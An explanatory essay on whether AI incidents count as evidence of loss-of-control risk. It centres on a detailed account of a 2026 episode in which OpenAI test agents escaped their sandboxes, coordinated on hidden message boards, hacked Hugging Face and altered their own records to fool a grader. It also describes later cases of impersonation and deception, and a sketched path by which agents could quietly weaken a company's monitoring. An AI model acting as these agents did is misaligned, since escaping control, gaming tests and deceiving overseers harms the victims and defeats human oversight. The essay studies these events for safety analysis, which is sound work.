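# Whether AI incidents count as evidence of loss-of-control risk, and how rival states interpret them

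## What would make an AI failure evidence of loss of control?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused or nearly caused harm. The most disputed incidents involve agents, which are AI models that take a series of actions on computers to complete a task, often without a person approving each step. Some researchers and officials see these incidents as early signs that people could lose control of AI systems and find it extremely difficult or impossible to regain. Others see them as faulty software, careless security or publicity. The disagreement matters between the United States and China, the two leading powers in AI, because neither is likely to slow down over a fear that the other does not share.

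Suppose a company is testing an agent on a hard programming problem. The agent runs in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems and the internet. During the night it finds a flaw in the sandbox, reaches the internet and enters another firm's servers, which hold a solution to the problem. Nobody told it to do this. In the morning an engineer notices the traffic and switches the agent off. The episode lasts nine hours, and the repairs take a week.

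A reading of an incident is an explanation of what kind of failure it was and what follows from it. This incident allows at least five. A safety researcher may see misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. The researcher may conclude that such systems resist control, expect more capable agents to break out in the same way with worse results, and want companies to hold off building stronger ones. A security engineer may answer that somebody misconfigured the sandbox and that a patch would fix it. A detective might suspect misuse, meaning harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. Perhaps an employee wanted the other firm's data and worded the task to get it. An intelligence officer could see the flaw in the sandbox as sabotage, meaning deliberate damage by a rival or an insider, disguised as a fault. A sceptical journalist may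 call the story hype, because a company that sells powerful agents benefits from stories about how powerful they are.

Several of these readings can be true of the same incident. The flaw somebody left in the sandbox explains how the agent could get out, but not why it did. An agent with different training might have stopped and reported the flaw. Misuse and loss of control can also coincide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international survey of the evidence, allows that people may instruct a system to undermine human control. Accounts of real incidents also mix the readings. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident monitor, attributed the break-in to both a "malfunction" and a failure of control and containment.

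### How bad a failure has to be

Whether the overnight escape was a loss of control depends on the definition used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only when one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The escape falls far short of that threshold, since one engineer ended it in the morning.

The threshold in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, is much lower. The Code describes the danger as people no longer being able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model, and the "or" suggests that losing any one of these abilities is enough. The agent was easy to shut down, but for nine hours nobody was reliably directing it, so on this wording the company arguably did lose control. The Code also requires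 companies that have signed it to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. The analysis of root causes can follow later, so competing readings of the event need not delay the report to the authorities.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI testing company Apollo Research, applied both definitions to a real case in which a coding agent wiped a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The case meets the Code's definition but not the Safety Report's, because regaining control was simple. They used the report's 2025 edition, which referred to "no clear path to regaining control", and noted that this wording left it unclear whether a case would count if recovery was possible but very expensive. The 2026 edition includes such cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses the older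 phrase and also includes cases where people passively hand over control, with no resistance from any machine.

Other definitions set an even lower threshold. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) starts from safety engineering, where control has failed whenever a system leaves the bounds that its designers set for safe operation. The paper stresses that this can happen even when every component works as it should. On that view, a security lapse is one of the ways in which people lose control, so calling an incident "only a security lapse" does not show that control was kept. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, quoted by Stix and colleagues, includes any system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", wording that covers many ordinary bugs.

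*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the Safety Report's definition but acknowledges that no definition is generally accepted. Stix and colleagues instead propose three degrees. "Deviation" covers harm that is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people can still contain with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control means a permanent outcome on the scale of human extinction. They put the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at roughly $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure they adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. The overnight escape falls well below that line, so it counts as a deviation.

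The high threshold is more useful for judging whether incidents are evidence. It defines loss-of-control risk as the chance that AI systems, now or as they grow more capable, bring about a situation from which recovery is extremely difficult or impossible. A small incident is then at most a clue to the size of that chance, and its significance still has to be established. If any unreliable behaviour counted as loss of control, every incident would be an instance of it by definition, and people could agree on the label while still disagreeing about the dangers that worried them.

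### Three claims that people run together

"We lost control of it" can mean that control failed in this case. Investigators can often establish that much from logs showing that the agent did something nobody had ordered and that nobody stopped it for a while.

It can also mean that control could fail on a far larger scale. This is a forecast, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for it. Systems would need the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a setting that gave them the access to do harm. The escape demonstrates one relevant capability, getting past a barrier, but does not test others, such as continuing to operate while people try to shut the system down. It is only one instance of a propensity, and a test environment with a security hole may be unlike anything the company would sell. The report, published in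 February 2026, concluded that the evidence could not reliably determine whether the behaviour of existing systems would scale up into loss of control. It also concluded that agents at the time could not work on their own for long enough to cause it, but this was before that summer's incidents.

The third meaning is that control is unattainable in principle. No single incident can show this, because the claim covers all possible designs. An escape does refute the claim that existing sandboxes always hold, but few people in the debate believe that. The best arguments about what is possible in principle do not come from incidents. Stix and colleagues, for example, argue that even if researchers solved misalignment completely, "pure malfunctions" would still occur now and then, because engineers cannot rule them out in advance. That argument does not depend on the escape, and the escape adds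 little to it.

Much of the disagreement after an incident arises because people answer one of these claims with evidence about another. A company that shows it has repaired the sandbox has addressed that incident but given very little evidence about whether loss of control is likely in the future. A campaigner who says the escape proves AI uncontrollable is using a single incident to decide whether AI can be controlled in principle.

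### How far one incident should move a belief

Incidents can be evidence about the forecast, and probability theory can measure how strong that evidence is if the claim being tested is exact. One such claim is that agents built by present methods will, as they grow more capable, keep getting around the limits developers set, even after developers have fixed every weakness they know of. For short, such systems will resist reliable control. This claim is narrower than loss of control itself, since people might live with evasive agents for years and always catch them in time. But an escape provides more evidence about this claim than about any other part of the forecast.

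The event needs to be defined just as carefully. Here, it means that during a year of testing, at least one agent leaves its sandbox and enters another firm's servers without being told to.

An observer begins with a prior, the probability that a person gives a claim before seeing the new evidence. Let it be 10%. The observer then asks two questions. How probable is the event if the claim is true? Say 0.6. How probable is it if the claim is false, and agents only ever get out through bugs, misuse or sabotage? Say 0.3. The first number divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, here 2. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

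$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.6}{0.10 \times 0.6 + 0.90 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.06}{0.33} \approx 0.18$$

It may help to picture a thousand possible worlds. In a hundred of them agents resist control, and sixty of those see an escape. In the other nine hundred agents do not, and 270 of those see an escape all the same. An observer who learns of an escape is in one of 330 worlds, and in sixty of them the worrying claim is true. Belief has gone from 10% to about 18%. That is a real change, and a long way from proof. (Someone who started at 1% would reach only 2%.)

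The result depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. If sandboxes are so leaky that ordinary bugs make an escape equally likely either way, at 0.6, the ratio is 1 and belief should stay at 10%. The worse a company's security, the less an escape reveals about its agents. Getting out of a flimsy sandbox is weak evidence, and getting out of one that skilled human attackers had failed to breach would be much stronger. Bad security is therefore a serious objection to drawing conclusions about the agents from an escape, though it does little to excuse the company.

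How much an event should change belief also depends on how it is described. Suppose investigators read the transcript, which records the agent's actions and, if the company kept it, its written reasoning. They find a note that the outside servers were off limits, and see that the agent then entered them anyway. If that detail has a probability of 0.5 when the claim is true and 0.1 when it is false, it multiplies the ratio by five, and belief rises to about 53%. Suppose they find instead that the task instructions told the agent to use any resource it could reach, a detail with a probability of 0.2 if the claim is true and 0.5 if it is false. Belief then drops to about 8%, below where it began. These numbers are invented, but in real cases too, the details of an escape can make it count against the worrying claim.

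A year without an escape is also evidence. On the original numbers, it should lower the observer's estimate from 10% to about 6%. Anyone who cites such a year as reassurance must therefore accept that an escape would be some cause for alarm.

Nobody has data on how often agents escape in worlds where control is hard or in worlds where it is easy, so people estimate the 0.6 and the 0.3 from their general picture of how AI works and how companies behave. That picture includes much of what they were arguing about in the first place. Suspicion of hype makes the estimates harder still, because outsiders usually learn of an incident from the company concerned. Their evidence is the company's report, so they have to ask how likely such a report would be if control were hard and how likely if it were easy.

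### Warning shots, and why rivals need the same one

Many people who worry about loss of control have hoped for a warning shot, a limited harmful event that shows a larger danger early enough to act on it and persuades people whom years of papers have not. *Preparing for a warning shot* defines the term as a public display of misalignment that falls short of threatening human existence. The forum discussion *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?* instead defines it by its effect, as anything that makes a substantial share of governments and researchers more worried, which could include a persuasive book as well as an incident.

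The essayist Gwern argues in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that warning shots are too ambiguous to settle the question, because a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition it does no terrible harm, so anyone who wants to can call it a minor bug and patch it. Gwern's example is Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that threatened users in 2023. The threats were empty, people found them funny, and Microsoft kept adjusting the product until the novelty wore off. People also disagree about whether near misses in other fields show that the danger is real or that the system works because everyone survived.

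The charge of circularity is fair against the definition by effect. It is less fair against someone who wrote down, before the event, how probable it would be on each view, because they made a commitment that could later count against them. Few people do this. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recalls that around 2010 some people expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its makers or tried to escape. Systems have since done both in laboratory tests and, by the companion's account, the response was indifference. There were reasons for this: the scenarios were contrived, the behaviour was infrequent, and the models may have been playing a role. Each is an argument, and some of them good ones, that the likelihood ratio was close to 1, meaning that the behaviour was about equally probable on either view.

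A more persuasive event would have to rule out those explanations. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* requires a single act to show both impressive technical ability and clear misalignment, and dismisses weaker cases such as an AI that occasionally writes insecure code. Such an event may be rare. One contributor to the discussion of warning-shot scenarios sees only a narrow range of capability between systems too weak to frighten anyone and systems too capable to fail, and expects systems in that range to wait before acting. Another replies that many clumsy failures will come first, and that developers will fix them one by one until only the patient, treacherous kind is left. On this view, the early failures are a warning only to people willing to generalise from them.

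People may not recognise the cause of even a large AI disaster at the time. Holly Elmore, in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, imagines an AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients across many hospitals. The first hospital reports a power outage, another reports a bad firmware update, and a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the true cause, much of the public has settled on another explanation or stopped following the story. Elmore concludes that people need to understand the danger beforehand to recognise it when it arrives. She is probably right about the psychology, but an event that persuades only those who already hold the right theory is poor evidence for that theory.

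How states interpret an AI incident matters more when they are rivals, and greater fear does not necessarily make them more cautious. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic model of a race to build artificial general intelligence, assumes that a catastrophe would hit both rivals whichever one caused it, and that the runner-up gets almost nothing. A warning shot may then convince both that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought without changing the pressure to go first, because it makes winning and losing look worse by the same amount. If each side trusts its own control more than its rival's, the model predicts that a warning shot speeds up the race. Suppose a government puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if its own laboratories win and 20% if its rival's do. The worse it expects a catastrophe to be, the more it gains by avoiding those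 extra ten percentage points of risk, and the stronger its reason to hurry. The exception in the model is a shock severe enough to make governments change the payoffs themselves, for instance by making developers liable for the damage.

Fear of an AI escape would restrain both Washington and Beijing only if each concluded that its own engineers might also fail to contain such a system. If American officials blamed a Chinese escape on Chinese carelessness, they would conclude that China must not win the AI race, and Chinese officials could draw the same conclusion about the United States from an American escape.

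## What happened in the AI incidents of 2026?

A real case resembles the invented overnight escape, but on a far larger scale. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, carried out the investigation. OpenAI gave them the transcripts of about 1,300 agents and decided which dates the transcripts covered.

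### A test that some agents could not pass

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can attack software. In each task, an agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to break in and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking in its public products. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to persist at long tasks and collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

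Some of the ExploitGym tasks had no solution, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a flaw lets an attacker in, and the developers had included many that do not. They estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible by the intended route. OpenAI's figure is lower. None of its models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. The difference may be because OpenAI's grader accepted any correct flag, no matter how the agent got it. Of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198.

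OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. But every sandbox could reach a shared server from which the agents installed software packages, and this let them communicate with each other.

### The earlier breaches

On 12 May, while OpenAI was still training the models, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the package server asking any other agent that found the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. A day later, an agent in the same training experiment used a Hugging Face user's access key, which somebody had left exposed online, to look for the file on Hugging Face. By 26 May, agents had found a way onto the internet through the package server, and some had used six more exposed keys to set up pages on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no link between this activity and the July break-in,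 but its agents were using strangers' Hugging Face accounts about two months before anyone at the company connected them with an attack there.

OpenAI had several chances to notice what the agents were doing. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and the internet. On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the package server, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff on call traced the activity to the test, saw that agents were using the server as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. The run continued for another week, until the agents' traffic crashed the server on 4 July.

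OpenAI's investigators found only then that agents had taken over the server. The investigators rebuilt it, which also wiped the message board, and tests resumed on 7 July. By OpenAI's account, the leaders handling the response did not know about the board or understand its significance, although colleagues had seen it twice. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). By 8 July, agents had built a new board using a different method.

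### From message board to break-in

The main message board of July started when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, and most of the others never appeared on the board.

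METR describes a fairly elaborate organisation among the agents. One agent with a large computing budget took over the notes of the board's founder and began assigning work. While active, it issued roughly a tenth of all assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. The agents developed conventions for claiming a job, calling a halt and vetoing a plan. They often followed these sensibly, though coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. Some agents with little budget left ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances so that the rest could learn from the results. Others hesitated, and their peers pressed them to go ahead.

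On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face access keys in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose information it should have kept private. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined in. That afternoon one of them began to run its own commands on Hugging Face's machines, and in under 13 hours the agents went from limited access on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

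Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. This is not the rate at which OpenAI's agents in general would attack another company. Agents usually found the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat, and once there they read many messages from others doing the same.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR suspects an outside process shut them down but does not know which one. The other agents continued less actively until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

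By then the agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of its source code. They had taken credentials for its databases, cloud services and internal messaging. They had also taken some private datasets and posted parts of them on public pages of the site. They had proposed a change to the company's private code, but the change never went into use. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with public models and datasets. The company had to rebuild the affected machines and replace its credentials, and was still checking whether the intruders had reached any customer's data.

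The attack had a second victim, a customer of the cloud computing company Modal. The agents had taken over a program the customer was running on Modal and used it as a base. Modal's chief technology officer confirmed this to reporters on 28 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). The agents did not get into Modal's own systems.

### What the agents wrote about it

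The agents' written reasoning strongly suggests that they did not mistake the attack for part of the test. METR found many agents that concluded it wasn't, and none that concluded it was. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote, referring to Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another acknowledged that attacking an outside company was beyond the intended scope, then gave its reasons for doing so anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

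A few agents held back. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines but chose not to, citing the ethical risk, though it kept using credentials it had no right to use. A third thought of emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email because it would amount to manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. Yet both were working through a computer that the group had hacked, and the one that vetoed the email was the one that had found the Hugging Face keys.

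Pressure from other agents could also override an agent's hesitation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that noted its instructions did not cover running code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board, with a six-minute deadline.

No agent is known to have reported the problem to a human. METR searched all the transcripts it had and found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and some thought they had no way to reach anyone. Others reported the problem to the message board instead.

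### How the supposed motive changed

OpenAI first said that the models had broken in to take test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Its announcement of 21 July described them as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" (OpenAI, 2026). Many people still understand the incident this way, as cheating on a test.

But most of the agents already had a correct answer. Within hours of the board's founding, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing it, and one of them had checked that the method worked. They held back from relying on it because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, which explains that the agent must not only submit a correct flag but also have obtained it through the intended flaw. The agents therefore expected a grader to read their transcripts and disqualify them. Much of the board's work over the following days went into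 finding ways to fool this grader, including altering the record of the agents' own actions. They attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the grader worked.

OpenAI had never set up such a check. Its grader checked only the flag, so the agents gained nothing by breaking into another company and could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

The evidence for the new motive is good but rough. METR had an AI model sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. For about 60 of them, the main aim was to understand or reach the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Most agents showed some interest in both, with 97 interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records. The researchers did not have time to check the sorting closely, and they warn that an agent might want old records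 for either purpose. OpenAI has not entirely dropped its first explanation either, and its technical report, which came out the same day, still describes the agents as trying to find solutions.

On either account the agents were "reward hacking", which means getting a good score by a route that the test's designers did not intend. The accounts differ on what would have stopped them. An agent whose only goal was the answer would have had no reason to continue once it had one. These agents had their answers by 9 July and attacked Hugging Face on 11 July, because they were trying to satisfy a nonexistent examiner that they had inferred from a paper. Better protection for the answer key would not have removed their reason to attack.

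### Who knew, and when

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through its automated monitoring, and its staff reconstructed the attack with the help of a Chinese AI model. The exact day of detection is slightly unclear. In its disclosure of Thursday 16 July, the company wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". But according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which draws on *The Wall Street Journal*, the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. The attack ended on Monday 13 July, so that would put the detection on Saturday 11 July, the day the attack began.

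Hugging Face had already informed law enforcement when it disclosed the attack on 16 July. CTech and Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cite Reuters reporting that the agency was the FBI, which heard about the attack before OpenAI had noticed anything. At that point Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it, but not whose they were. It suspected either a commercial model that somebody had tricked into ignoring its rules or a freely available model with no restrictions, so for several days it reasonably took the incident for misuse.

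OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face's public notice. On 17 July, as a customer, it asked the company whether the intruders had reached any of OpenAI's data. Two days later OpenAI's monitoring raised a separate alert because agents that were still running had broken deep into its own research systems. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on another online service. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, and it recognised two of the credentials as ones it had replaced because of the break-in. The companies realised they were investigating the same event. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

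Press reports give OpenAI's delay as either seven days, from the end of the attack to its discovery on 20 July, or about ten, from the start of the attack to the announcement. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but the alert concerned a different intrusion and came six days after Hugging Face had stopped the first. OpenAI has since installed a system that monitors agents' written reasoning, and estimates that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

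Reports of the attack's length vary because people measured different things. Hugging Face counts about two and a half days inside its systems, from 11 to 13 July. Its forensic record covers four and a half days. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* dates this longer period from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, including the agents' preparations elsewhere. The "matter of hours" in some press reports fits the time the agents needed to spread once they could run commands on Hugging Face's machines. The six-day figure is the time the researchers from METR and Redwood spent at OpenAI's offices, over three visits, and not the length of the attack.

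### What came out later

The public learned what had happened in stages, and each disclosure put the start of the events earlier. The account given on 21 July was of a single test that had gone wrong. A week later, Hugging Face published its technical timeline. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, called the timeline extremely detailed but noted that OpenAI had yet to explain fully how its agents got out. On the day the timeline was published, OpenAI added that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more accounts during other tests. OpenAI said it had found no other case on the scale of Hugging Face.

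In a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, OpenAI staff disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and had compromised OpenAI's own package server before attacking anyone else. They also said that the company had wiped the board in early July, but the agents had rebuilt it.

The reports of 26 August revealed the failure to act on the alert of 27 June and partly explained where the behaviour came from. OpenAI had reviewed its training records and found that, during one training run, agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken. The training process had sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent that had to re-create a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to reach the original, copied it and received full credit. Training makes a model more likely to repeat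 whatever earns a reward, so OpenAI had probably been teaching the habit by accident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported that Alabama's attorney general had sent the company a subpoena that week. The OpenAI report is the company's account of its own conduct. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the outside researchers assessed only the events of 7 to 13 July, not the earlier warnings or OpenAI's response to them.

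### The later intrusions and OpenAI's response

The intrusion that finally alerted OpenAI took place on 19 July, when agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and read passwords and keys that the company kept in a protected store. In a separate test that day, agents running on a different unreleased model came across keys and code that the earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to take over the server again. OpenAI describes this second model as related to Astra, which it was then preparing to release, but with different later training. OpenAI's monitoring caught the activity within hours. The company found no effect on customers' data, but it had to rebuild the cluster, and it stopped all work with the research model behind the Hugging Face attack.

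Nor is the behaviour peculiar to OpenAI's models. METR notes that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards.

OpenAI expects many other models, including freely available ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. In its technical report, the company also warns that attackers will deliberately use groups of agents like these against their targets.

OpenAI has changed how it runs risky tests. According to its technical report, high-risk code from its models must now run inside isolated virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls. The new monitoring system pages staff at any hour for the most serious alerts, and they can end an experiment. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity.

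## Were they loss of control, bad security or hype?

By September 2026 hardly anyone denied that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, but people disagreed about what to call it, whom to blame and whether worse would follow. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes two newer cases. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki as a message board. From 26 May they made some edits while posing as its administrator, using an account name that differed from the real one by one Cyrillic letter. In the other, during tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent invented several human identities to persuade a real maintainer to accept malicious code into a public software project. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Later in September, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus,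 2026) cited an Axios count that covered far more incidents, including some that did not involve OpenAI, though most had done no known harm.

### How much of a warning

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and evidence of what capable agents can do "without proper safeguards". On this account, the remedy is better safeguards, and slower development when safeguards fall behind. Nate Soares, who directs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also called it a "warning shot" but drew a much stronger conclusion. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he took the warning to be "to not make them smarter" and thought that heeding it would probably require global collaboration.

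Ajeya Cotra, one of the two METR researchers who investigated the attack, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She compares it with the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that it passed. In July, over a thousand agents worked together for days to defeat a grader and cover their tracks. Cotra thinks another jump of that size could lead agents to keep a hidden group of themselves running inside an AI company, and that they will probably be capable of this within six months. That group could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company handed over more of its work, the group could gain control of AI development itself, and by then governments and armies might depend on the same systems.

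The 50% is a distance along a scale with a beginning and an end but no units, not a probability. The remaining half also includes the steps with the least evidence. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, is willing to say that the agents went rogue, but its *On the Loose* (2026) points out that they never copied themselves off OpenAI's computers. Cotra acknowledges that they also made little effort to hide from people. One commenter on her essay listed possible routes to a takeover, from nanotechnology to nuclear threats, and thought most of them out of reach within six months. Another replied that Cotra's six months applied only to the hidden foothold, and an explanation she added on 30 August supports this reading.

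Cotra's evidence about concealment is better than her number. In about 7% of the transcripts she and her colleagues studied, an agent pretended to run one command while running another in the background. These deceptions were small, fairly obvious and aimed at an automated grader, but they altered the same records that a human investigator would read. She therefore doubts that the next warning will be as clear.

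The cooperation alarmed Clark (2026), a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, who worries in *Import AI 471* that AI systems coordinate better than people do, and much faster. The speed is hard to dispute, but "better" goes too far, since one agent complained on the board that other agents' programs were blocking its queue and that they had ignored requests to pause.

If the break-in was a warning about agents in general, and not just OpenAI's blunder, similar behaviour should turn up in other organisations and on other tasks. The British case supports the first reading, because a government institute with its own test environment ran into an agent that deceived strangers. The jump to tens of thousands of cases shows that such behaviour was common, but not that it was growing, because companies found many of those cases by going back through old records.

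### Would better security have been enough?

Security specialists were the least impressed. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) quotes Dan Guido of the firm Trail of Bits, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Klonick, a law professor, thinks the evidence shows ordinary companies cutting corners. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, is harsher, saying in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that very basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident. In September the conservative site Townhall took up a similar reading in *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (Bolt, 2026), which reported on a claim that the cause was human error.

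OpenAI has since supplied most of the evidence for this view. It had tools that monitor agents' written reasoning but was not running them on these tests. It had also left out the protections it uses in its public products. The company later measured how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym, the hacking test the agents were taking. Adding ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could cut that rate more than a hundredfold.

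This hundredfold reduction is the best support anyone has found for the security reading, under which ordinary protections would have solved the problem without any change to the model. But about 700 agents took part in the attack, so if the same reduction had applied in July, about seven would still have been willing. Seven agents might have achieved nothing, but a single agent found the Hugging Face keys and posted them for all the others, and the attack grew because agents recruited one another. Nobody knows how small the willing group would have to be to prevent an attack from growing this way.

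The agents' skill and OpenAI's carelessness both contributed to the escape. Klonick wrote in July that the models got out because "someone left the door open", which the technical findings of August only partly support. The agents broke through using previously unknown flaws in the package server's software. But OpenAI had chosen to connect every sandbox to that server, and some of its staff had already watched agents misuse it. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

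### Were the agents only doing as they were told?

The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* that systems built for ExploitGym, a hacking test, are supposed to get around network restrictions and hack into servers. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, made a similar point to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*: "It was asked to do something, and it did it."

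The assignment explains why OpenAI had switched off the filters and why the agents were looking for weaknesses at all. But each assignment named a target, and many agents wrote that Hugging Face was not it. The agents that found the board also behaved differently from one another. OpenAI quotes one that saw its peers breaking into Hugging Face's servers and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." The agents that attacked and the agents that refused had the same kind of assignment and the same hole in the sandbox, so neither can explain the difference. Some of it may be chance, because these models produce their output partly at random, but training determines how likely a model is to attack.

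An agent's "choice" here means that a differently trained model, given the same task and the same security hole, would have acted differently. It doesn't require consciousness. OpenAI's fixes depend on training making this difference. The company is now training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents, which would be pointless if the task and the security hole fully explained what happened.

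Agents have also broken into systems when their assignment was not hacking. In late September OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had got into Australian and US government databases after failing to complete their tasks. The economist John Quiggin (2026), in *We don't need to panic about AI*, gives a request for Australian medicine statistics as an example of how ordinary such a task can be. These cases contradict the view that agents break in only when told to. The journalist Eoin Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, objects that nobody seems to have forbidden it. He infers from a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the agents had no restriction against hacking outside servers. That is wrong for the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI had meant to keep those agents off the internet altogether, but it may be right about internet access in some of the later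 cases. Even so, a person asked to look up statistics does not normally need to be told not to break in.

Quiggin's main concern is blame. When network failures at the phone companies Telstra and Optus left Australians unable to reach emergency services, everyone blamed the companies rather than the computers. Quiggin is right to want AI companies held responsible in the same way. OpenAI trained the model, set the task and left the opening, so it is no less responsible if the attack is traced to the agents' choices. The comparison is less useful for predicting what happens next, because a failed telephone exchange does not work around the repair, whereas OpenAI's agents had rebuilt their message board within about a day of the tests resuming.

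### The trouble with "rogue"

Many of the critics object mainly to the language used to describe the incidents. Anika Collier Navaroli's Columbia Journalism Review column *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (2026) describes a child who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi by remembering from an earlier holiday that the password was a surname and a room number. Nobody would say the child had escaped containment. Navaroli cites Associated Press guidance that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand", and that reporters should explain what a system does, how well it works and who built it.

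Talk of rogue machines moves responsibility away from the people who run them. On PBS, for example, a guest said that AI had committed a felony, and the host, Jeffrey Goldberg, clarified, "Not OpenAI, the company, but A.I. itself." No court would accept that division of guilt, but a company facing lawsuits might welcome it.

However, the complaint about language makes no predictions about the incident, so it can only be tested by describing the events without the offending words. About 700 running copies of two models, each assigned to break into one program, took part in sending commands to another company's servers, and many first produced text stating that the task did not cover those servers. This description is still alarming, although it attributes no wants or feelings to the models. The hotel story leaves out the equivalent of that text. A closer parallel would be a child who said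 that the room next door belonged to somebody else and then went in.

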